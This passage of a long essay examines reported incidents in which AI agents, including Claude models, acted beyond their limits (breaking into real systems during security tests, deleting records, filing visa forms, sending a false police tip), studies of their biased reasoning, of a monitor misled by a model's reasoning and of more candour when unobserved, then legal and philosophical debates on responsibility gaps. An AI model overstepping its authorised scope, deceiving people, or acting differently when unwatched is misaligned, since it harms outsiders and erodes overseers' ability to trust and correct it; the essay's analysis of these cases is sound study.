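If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted at least some hours. An officer might have gone back to the street to look for the anonymous witness, or told the family that somebody had come forward. The tip's vagueness made it more dangerous, because investigators who already suspected a man could have taken "the description" to be his and counted an invented tip as support for their theory. None of this happened, and an anonymous message has much less authority than a Robodebt notice. But a spam filter kept the tip from investigators, and Anthropic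 could not have counted on that.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, models exploited software flaws to run commands on outside servers, or obtained data that a website offered only for a fee. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to the New York Times report cited in Stan (2026), *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) says the agents submitted them in May and August, after practice versions of the site had failed to load.

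Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. That describes the visa forms well but fits the Philadelphia tip less well, because there the model chose a bad task and completed it without meeting any obstacle.

Anthropic wrote that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can't work out how common such behaviour is, because the company did not publish how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions.

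### Four intrusions during security tests

Anthropic considers those cases much less serious than four intrusions it had disclosed earlier. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a secret piece of data. The instructions did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise, and they stated that the model had no internet access, when a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

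The table summarises the incidents, as described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Model | What it did to outsiders | How it described its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's live database | Repeatedly called them a simulation |
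| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it |
| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems | Took them for a copy of the internet, then realised they were real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |

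Anthropic believes that the 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, which limited the damage. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the organisations in the three incidents disclosed in July had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

On 30 July Anthropic described those three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had apparently attacked real targets because they treated them as part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner. On this account, the models acted on wrong information they had been given.

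By September Anthropic no longer accepted this explanation. The explanation had relied on the models' written reasoning, which often called the internet a simulation. Anthropic wrote that it had been wrong to draw firm conclusions about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had since found evidence that the models were too ready to conclude that their surroundings were fake, which it called biased reasoning: interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify what the model is doing. It also found what it called recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm.

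### The evidence against the first explanation

The best evidence of biased reasoning comes from comparing Mythos 5 with separate copies of the same model. Investigators showed the copies, piece by piece, the information that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it dealt with. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly done so for only about 1 per cent during the incident. The model could therefore recognise a real system when it saw the evidence fresh, but did not do so, or not openly, while following a plan that depended on the system being fake.

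To test whether the belief mattered, the investigators used resampling, which meant restarting the model from a chosen point in the record, changing something it had just read, and observing what it did next. Near the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the system was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of the reruns, roughly as often as without the added signs.

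Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet deterred the model. With that statement, it never used its original route, but in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders to stay within the exercise also worked, but not for long. When a reminder was the last thing Mythos 5 had read, it stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time. If it had taken three steps since the reminder, it stopped only 40 per cent of the time.

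Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the investigators gave it clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model's decision to stop looks more like luck, since it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to conceal its actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. In this sense, the intrusions were free of malice, but the models were still not easy to supervise. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor, like the model, concluded from the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the investigators said that no operator would read them, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic calls this effect small, but it is a reason not to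 treat the model's statements to its operators as a full account.

The configuration error can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope of a similar exercise in which the testers had connected it to the internet on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported this in August. It happened in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

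The way developers reward models during training may be part of the problem. If a training task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by cheating, and it may learn to pursue success by any available means. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside infrastructure and tried to evade its monitors. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations, and the company has found no single cause of the real incidents. It suspects that flawed tasks contributed, and in a spring review it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments it was using for training.

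Newer models do better, but they still misbehave too often to be trusted with an open connection. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30 per cent of cases. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the four intrusions independently.

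### Whether a model can be reckless

In law, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, but Anthropic's definition does not mention awareness. An earlier definition, summarised in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, does not mention it either. It covers any model that ignores an explicit or common-sense safety constraint. Both would include conduct that a lawyer would call merely negligent.

Calling the model reckless would require evidence of something that works like awareness of risk, though it would not have to be conscious, at least by Dennett's test. The model's own account is not enough, as Anthropic learned between July and September. A better test is to strengthen the signs of danger and watch both the model's estimate of the risk and its conduct. If the estimate doesn't change, the model is overlooking the danger, which resembles negligence. If the estimate rises and the model carries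 on anyway, "reckless" begins to fit.

Mythos 5 followed the reckless pattern when it was about to publish the package. It wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, then decided that it was probably in a simulation. But it abandoned its original route when the danger was beyond doubt. In the Model Penal Code's terms, this behavior looks more like recklessness than knowledge, which requires near certainty.

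Mythos 5 may instead have just been continuing what it was already doing, with its comments about risk having little influence on its actions. The reminders had much less effect after only three steps, and a person who weighs a risk and accepts it does not usually forget an order that quickly. The methods also have weaknesses, since the model's answers changed with the wording of the questions and Anthropic relied on other language models to classify most of them. "Reckless" reasonably describes how Mythos 5 behaved, but the evidence that it was aware of the risk is only suggestive.

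Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's attack reckless, but the word fits this model less well. Suppose a company hires a security tester to break into its own network, and he attacks another firm with the same name because he never checked the address. Most people would call him careless, and would call him reckless only if he suspected the mistake and carried on. Opus 4.7 almost never questioned its assumption, and it often held back when it saw signs that it lacked permission.

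Even less is known about Haiku 4.5. A person who typed "I recall seeing someone" without having seen anyone would be lying to the police, but the model may have been producing sample text for a form, as it might enter "Jane Smith" in a demonstration. Anthropic has not published experiments that would show whether the model distinguished a practice form from one a detective might read.

A model that overlooks a limit may need only a clearer instruction. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence is a claim that may be false. A model that notices the limit and continues needs different training, or a program that blocks the action.

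### Why hacking law may reach nobody

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Under some of its provisions, recklessness about the resulting damage is enough, but the access must still be intentional. A human who did what Opus 4.7 did would have to persuade a jury that he honestly thought he had permission, while one who did what Mythos 5 did would have to persuade them that he thought he wasn't on the real internet.

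That intent is hard to find in these cases. Anthropic's staff intended the models to attack a fictional target inside a sealed system, not a real company. The models behaved as if they had aims, but a court can't convict a model, because it is not a legal person. A company can commit crimes, but courts ordinarily look for the guilty state of mind in its employees. Software is not an employee, so prosecutors can't simply attribute the model's apparent aim to the company to establish its guilt.

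The false tip raises the same difficulty. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing that they have none. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, and the model that wrote it can't be a defendant.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has pointed out that an agent may do something a person could be prosecuted for. "And yet no one could be liable under current law," he said, as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. His point is persuasive for hacking prosecutions but goes too far if it includes every civil claim, because a company whose records an agent deleted could still try to sue for negligence. The company would have to show that the developer or its testing partner had failed to take reasonable care, and an unchecked internet connection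 would be good initial evidence. It might still be unclear which of the two should pay. Stanciuc reports that it is similarly unclear whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it.

Before July, Anthropic could say that it had not expected a supposedly sealed exercise to reach the internet. A court could more easily find a developer reckless if it now ran the same kind of test without checking the connection, because it would know what might happen. That finding would help a victim who sued, but it would not meet the hacking law's requirement of intent.

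### Late disclosure and the official responses

The people affected by these incidents often learned of them long afterward. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government that learns of a breach three months late can do little to limit it and must rely heavily on the developer's records to find out what the agent did.

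The White House responded to Anthropic's report on the day it came out. Its Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had created five days earlier, told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate late notification and called the requirement "not optional", according to Cross. Anthropic said it had already briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved.

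Prompt reporting would have helped in Philadelphia only after 28 September, because a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed. A company that rarely examines its agents' logs will have fewer incidents to report. Unless the government also says how closely developers must monitor their agents, a demand for prompt reporting could put the more careful companies at a disadvantage.

The administration otherwise prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, according to Stanciuc. Liability works only if the law gives victims someone to sue and a claim that can succeed, so members of Congress have proposed bills on developers' liability.

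A European regulator may act first. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the European Union's AI Act exempts research and therefore does not cover these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption they describe would include tests in which developers remove a model's safeguards to find out how much damage it can do.

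## Whether anyone can be blamed when nobody meant the harm

If nobody is liable under hacking law when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, Congress could amend the law. But some philosophers think a machine that learns can do harm for which nobody deserves blame, however well legislators draft the rules. Others reply that somebody is nearly always at fault, and that saying otherwise helps the guilty escape notice.

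### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre in Germany, introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article of the same name.

1. We can fairly blame a person for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator answers for what happens when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
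3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation, so neither has enough control.
4. The machine itself is not a candidate for blame.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody to blame.

Matthias takes the fourth step for granted. He also expects the gap to widen, because he thinks people will not give up learning machines when simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot pet that nobody programmed to gallop learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

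The third premise moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this event" to "nobody had control". Suppose a man owns a dog that bites about one visitor in fifty. He can't tell whom it will bite next, but if he leaves the gate open, he is to blame for the next bite. Matthias rejects this kind of reply in a footnote because a statistic about a machine's performance doesn't guarantee against errors. But people blame each other for taking bad risks even though they rarely have guarantees about anything. A company that lets a robot experiment with its gait around toddlers can foresee collisions, even if it never considered that the robot might gallop.

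According to another footnote, a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. If so, the gap covers only harms of a kind that no careful person would have expected. Few well-known cases qualify. Robodebt's formula did not learn, and Facebook had received warnings about Myanmar years before 2017. The false tip to the Philadelphia police comes closer, but a company that lets an agent invent tasks on random websites can expect it to fill in the wrong form eventually.

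### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the argument to a more disturbing case. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI recognises the surrender and attacks for reasons such as the cost of guarding prisoners, not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

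The programmers are at fault if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could pick the wrong targets. Sparrow also thinks that the more the machine decides from its own experience, the less responsible they are for its choices, much as parents stop being responsible for their children once they leave home. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as he would by ordering an artillery barrage. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and if the machine does choose, punishing the officer means punishing him for a decision he did not control. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that might make us pity it, and no existing weapon is close to being able to.

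Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that no adult controls each killing but too immature to answer for it themselves. He believes a just war requires somebody to answer for every death, so he concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons.

The comparison with children partly undermines his argument, because most people blame the commanders who send children to fight. The International Criminal Court's first conviction, in 2012, was of a Congolese militia leader, Thomas Lubanga, for recruiting children and using them in combat. He was guilty of this whatever the children went on to do. In the same way, an army can deserve blame for deciding to use an unreliable weapon.

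Himmelreich (2019) challenges the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that they can be responsible because they are in command. An officer who can keep an autonomous aircraft on the ground has some control over whether it does harm, even if he can't choose its targets. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility across the whole chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. That person would have a strong reason to keep bad weapons out of service, and could hardly call it unfair if he later had to resign. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make him guilty of something he could not have foreseen.

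### Many hands, and the nearest pair of hands

Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996 and restated them in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote. The first is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility for an outcome that several people caused. The others are the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, the temptation to blame the computer, and companies' practice of owning software without accepting liability for it.

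One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s. Several of them died. The software contained errors, and the manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks that protected patients on earlier models and was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. Operators had grown used to cryptic error messages and often pressed a key to continue. Failings by several people contributed to the deaths, and no single person caused them.

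On this view, responsibility exists but is hard to find because it is spread out. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that harm from AI leaves many people responsible, and that the practical difficulty is how to deal with so many. Robodebt fits this well, since investigators needed years to establish who had misled whom.

Still, dividing blame among many people can't always account for the whole harm. Suppose ten people each make a small, forgivable slip, and the slips combine to kill a man. All ten are slightly to blame, but nobody has done anything as bad as the result. The man's family may reasonably feel that something is missing that a better investigation would not supply.

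When nobody meant the harm, people may put too much blame on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) counts such cases as a type of liability gap, because the law holds the wrong person liable.

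In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was in control, and relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had created a job that required someone to stay alert for hours while doing almost nothing, which people are known to be bad at.

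### Whether a gap would matter

Some critics, including Daniel Tigard in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard points out that responsibility has several aspects, including whether an act reflects on someone's character, whether they owe an explanation and whether others may hold them to account. One of these can apply when another does not. Anthropic, for example, could explain what its agents had done and change its tests, even if none of its employees deserved punishment. This is a good reason not to despair, but it doesn't refute Matthias, because giving an explanation is not the same as being to blame.

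Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also divide responsibility into parts, but they find a possible gap in each of four. The first is the culpability gap that Matthias described. A gap in moral accountability opens when the people using a system can't explain what they did with it, like the Dutch civil servant who had to review files without knowing why they had scored highly. A gap in public accountability leaves citizens unable to get an answer from officials. A gap in active responsibility opens when the people who build or run a system don't recognise that preventing harm is their job.

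These gaps can arise even with software that doesn't learn, and they need different remedies. A list of reasons for each score would have helped the Dutch reviewer, but it would not help an engineer who thinks safety is another department's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating any one remedy as the whole solution. They want designers to plan the people and the machine together, so that the system responds to human reasons and someone understands both the system and their own duties.

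Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps in responsibility but denies that these gaps have to be a problem. *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This reply relies too heavily on the word "gap", because Königs could instead say that sometimes nobody is to blame, as after an earthquake. Whether the absence of blame matters depends on what blaming someone would have achieved.

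In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher even welcomes some responsibility gaps in decisions where every option is terrible. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor who chooses between them may carry the guilt for life, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare her. This is plausible when people have agreed on a careful rule beforehand. It does not extend to most administrative decisions, because tasks such as checking a payslip involve no tragic choice. The officials who would otherwise have to answer for those decisions gain the most from a gap.

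Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that much of this disagreement repeats an older one about reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. People who think blame is essentially deserved resentment will sometimes find nobody who deserves it, while those who see blame mainly as a way of getting people to do better can almost always find a use for it.

### Evil without a mind, and tools without values

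In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that a machine can do evil even if it can't be guilty. On their account, a thing is a moral agent, even without a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, can act without an outside prompt, can change the rules by which it acts, and can cause good or evil. A search-and-rescue dog is a source of good although it has no idea of morality. In the same way, a program can be a source of evil, and we can modify, disconnect or delete it without supposing that it is guilty or responsible.

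This "mindless morality" lets us say that the Dutch risk model discriminated without claiming that it disliked anyone. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, objects that computers never act independently of the intentions of the people who design and use them, so computers matter morally but are not moral agents. Calling the program a source of evil could also distract from those people, which is the scapegoating that Nissenbaum warned about. Floridi and Sanders don't deny that people can be responsible as well, so the risk comes from how others use their idea.

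The philosopher Hyungrae Noh thinks AI systems should share the duty to deal with the harm they cause, according to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. It is hard to see what a duty means for something that can't understand it. Developers could build a program that detects and reports its own errors, but the duty to build it would be theirs.

A related dispute is whether technology has values. Joseph Pitt defends the view behind the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." He argues that only people have values, and that nobody who inspected a bridge or its blueprints could point to where the values are.

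Langdon Winner argued in a 1980 essay that a technology's design can harm people even when nobody means it to. One of his examples is a mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that made economic sense only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. Winner wrote that nobody had plotted against small farmers, but the design favoured their larger competitors.

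Pitt can correctly reply that the researchers and the farmers made the choices, not the harvester. But a designer who can foresee whom a machine will hurt is partly responsible for the harm, whether the values lie in the machine or in people. The common excuse that only a tool's users do wrong is therefore reasonably good for the maker of a router, but weak for the maker of a library of Falun Gong signatures.

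The theory that only users can do wrong works even less well for software that responds to its user. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Krook (2026) reports in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that Chail had told a chatbot this was his purpose, and it had answered "That's very wise". The crossbow could equally have been used for target practice, but the chatbot encouraged this particular plan. Krook argues that AI agents are actors rather than mere tools, and describes how an agent given a lawful task might commit a crime by hiring people who did not know what they were helping to do. The theory leaves a responsibility gap in that case, because the user asked for nothing illegal and the developer is excused in advance.

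### Whom people blame

Jurors, voters and employers will assign much of the blame, whatever philosophers conclude. Carro and Lagnado (2026) recruited 689 people in Britain and the United States for five online studies, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Each participant read a story about hacked bank accounts and rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. The table shows the average blame ratings from the second and third studies.

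| What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to hack accounts, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told a person to make money, and he chose hacking | 94 | 25 |

When only one party had chosen to break the law, participants mostly blamed that party. When both had taken part knowingly, they blamed the human more, whether he had given the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. Participants still gave the user who had only asked for money a score of 50, even though they also blamed the AI.

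The fourth study added a developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that its system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both, although a lawyer would probably call the first reckless and the second negligent. The user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

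The fifth study split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the story where the user had only asked for money, the blame she received fell from 50 to 28, even though participants rated each party separately rather than dividing a fixed total. A lawyer might therefore influence a jury by describing the same product as one system or as two.

Courts can't make an AI system pay, so any fault jurors would assign to it has to go elsewhere. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined where it goes by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories, which included a fake kidnapping and an AI system that deleted a business's data. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. After being told that the AI could not legally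 be at fault, they divided it again.

In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. The share of fault they gave the AI was only weakly related to how much self-control or feeling they saw in the AI systems they used (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). Many of them seem to have faulted the AI without assuming it had a mind, much as Floridi and Sanders would.

Three participants gave identical answers at first about a leaked manuscript, then went different ways.

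| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second round, first participant | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second round, second participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second round, third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's share to the company, while the second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third moved it to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's share. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the law deducted her own share of the fault, she could recover $90,000 under the first verdict but $75,000 under the third.

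Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share. That figure includes people like the second participant, whose answer was sensible. Excluding such proportional changes, blame still leaked to the victim or the user in 27 per cent of cases. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would, but the result suggests that even the victim can end up in Elish's crumple zone.

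In the final round, the researchers explained legal rules that set fault thresholds, so that a small change in fault can decide who pays for everything. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues infer that legislators could make careless deployers and users each liable for all of the victim's recoverable loss without tempting many jurors to invent fault. This would protect the victim when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

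### Intent at each layer of the system

Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, would stop looking for one person who meant the harm. In a proposal that circulated in November 2026, Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes an AI system's output as the product of human intentions at five layers:

- Layer 0: somebody chooses the objective that the system will pursue.
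- Layer 1: the developer selects training data and decides which behaviour to reward.
- Layer 2: the deployer chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards.
- Layer 3: the user writes a prompt.
- Layer 4: users and operators watch for harm after release and correct it.

At each layer, an investigator asks whether the choice was this party's, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility the party therefore bears. The more specifically a party intended the actual output, the larger its share. With Grok's antisemitic replies, for example, the users' hostile posts belong to layer 3, and xAI's instruction to match the tone of those posts belongs to layer 2.

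Hilbert uses dice to explain the difference in specificity. The maker of a die that can land only one way intends every result, while the maker of a fair die intends only the odds. Suppose five sixes in a row would set off an explosion. A customer who rolls five times has a 1 in 7,776 chance of setting it off, so the maker can't say which customer will be hurt. But if a million customers do this, about 129 will set it off, and a maker who knows this can't plead that the die was unpredictable. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. This is a good answer to Matthias's footnote about statistics, since a company can be to blame for the odds it chose.

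The proposal is less convincing about intent. Facebook's engineers deliberately gave weight to comments and shares, but that doesn't mean they intended to promote hatred. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to say we don't intend the means we choose to reach our ends. But most of the harm from a ranking program or a chatbot is a side effect, not a means. In practice, Hilbert grades each party by what it knew or should have known, so his method will usually lead to a finding of recklessness or negligence, and rarely of intent.

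Hilbert also argues that in existing systems the chain of human intention never breaks. That may be true, but people can make choices that lead to harm without being at fault. A burglar's parents chose to have a child, for example, but nobody blames them for the burglary. If every party in the chain took proper care, no one is to blame for the harm that results. He also acknowledges that the law lacks clear rules for dividing responsibility when several companies did fall short.

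### Blame, compensation and prevention

Even when nobody is to blame for a harm, somebody may still have a duty to pay for it, and somebody may have a duty to stop it happening again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability. Matthias deliberately treats the two together and concludes that the manufacturer of a learning machine can be neither blamed nor held liable. But his premises are about when blame is fair, so they support only his conclusion about blame.

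Paying for harm without blaming anyone is not new, as one of Matthias's own examples shows. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and Matthias says that society bears the cost, as it does through taxes and insurance.

Custers and colleagues distinguish three grounds for making someone pay: being at fault, being able to prevent the harm, and benefiting from the activity. Only the first depends on blame. A firm that profits from robot pets can reasonably owe medical costs to a child injured by one, even if its engineers did everything right. Maritime law goes further by allowing claims against a ship itself, which nobody thinks is guilty. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a court can seize a ship and sell it to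 pay for the damage it caused, because the owner may be abroad or hard to find.

The duty to prevent harm doesn't depend on past fault either. Suppose no careful engineer would have expected the robot pet to gallop. The first collision may then be nobody's fault, but the manufacturer now knows what the robot can do, and will be to blame for a second if it changes nothing. This gap in responsibility lasts only until somebody learns of the harm, though that can take months, as it did with the false tip in Philadelphia.

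## Laws that assign liability without asking what the machine intended

People have to pay for harm that was nobody's fault only where a law says so. Many laws, including those on fraud, defamation of politicians and most crimes, make liability depend on what somebody intended. When software causes the harm, its owner can argue that no employee intended it and that a program can't intend anything. Legislators and judges have found several ways around this defense, but each works for only some kinds of harm.

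### Two theories about intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging AI by objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, regardless of intent. Only people and firms can be responsible, so whoever designs, trains or uses a program must take reasonable care to reduce its risks. A firm should not get an easier standard by replacing a human with a program. For example, if the law requires the highest care from a human trustee, it should require the same from a firm that gives the trustee's job to AI.

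Ayres and Balkin would change the law most where it now protects people by requiring proof of their actual state of mind. An American politician who sues over a false accusation must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The rule exists so that people don't keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit. A program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin would require only proof that its designers were careless. But the company behind the program can still fear lawsuits. If it had to pay for every careless error about a senator, it might make its chatbot refuse to discuss senators at all, and readers would lose a source of information.

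Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, start from the observation that legal intent has never been a simple report on somebody's mind. In 1954 a Virginia court held a man to a contract to sell his farm, although he said he had signed it as a joke, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people or firms behind the system. They list five considerations:

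- whether the system chose its own steps,
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles,
- whether its design led people to rely on it,
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour,
- how risky the setting was, for example because children used the system.

The first two resemble the evidence from which a jury infers a person's intent, but the fourth does not, because a program that nobody can explain may be behaving at random. The fourth is a reason to hold somebody liable, and calling the result "intent" overstates what has been found.

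The theories are closer than their titles suggest, because Ayres and Balkin would also let courts presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. But the theories can still lead to different verdicts. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent to buy steel on the best terms available. The firm has tested the agent, forbidden it to lie and checked samples of its messages. The agent still invents a cheaper offer from a supplier's rival, and the supplier cuts its price by €20,000. The supplier then discovers the lie and sues for fraud, which requires an intent to deceive.

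If the court asks only whether the firm took reasonable care, as Ayres and Balkin propose for such claims, the firm has a good defence. Gervais and Nay would more readily treat the lie as intentional and attribute it to the firm, as a court would if a human negotiator had told it. In their negotiation experiment, agents invented budget limits and costs without being told to, which suggests that firms should expect such lies.

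The verdicts could also differ in the other direction. If a badly tested chatbot tells one user, once, that a senator took a bribe, the poor testing is enough for Ayres and Balkin. Under Gervais and Nay's list, a single error with no plan behind it doesn't look like intent, so the senator would probably find it harder to show the equivalent of malice.

Gervais and Nay have the better answer in the steel case, because the supplier lost the same amount whether a person or a machine told the lie. They don't extend their approach to criminal law, where they would ask whether people deployed the machine recklessly and disregard its apparent intent. They think each published experiment on agents that persist or deceive makes it harder for a firm to plead ignorance.

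### What the EU bans by effect

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a few uses of AI. One ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. It applies only if the technique impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

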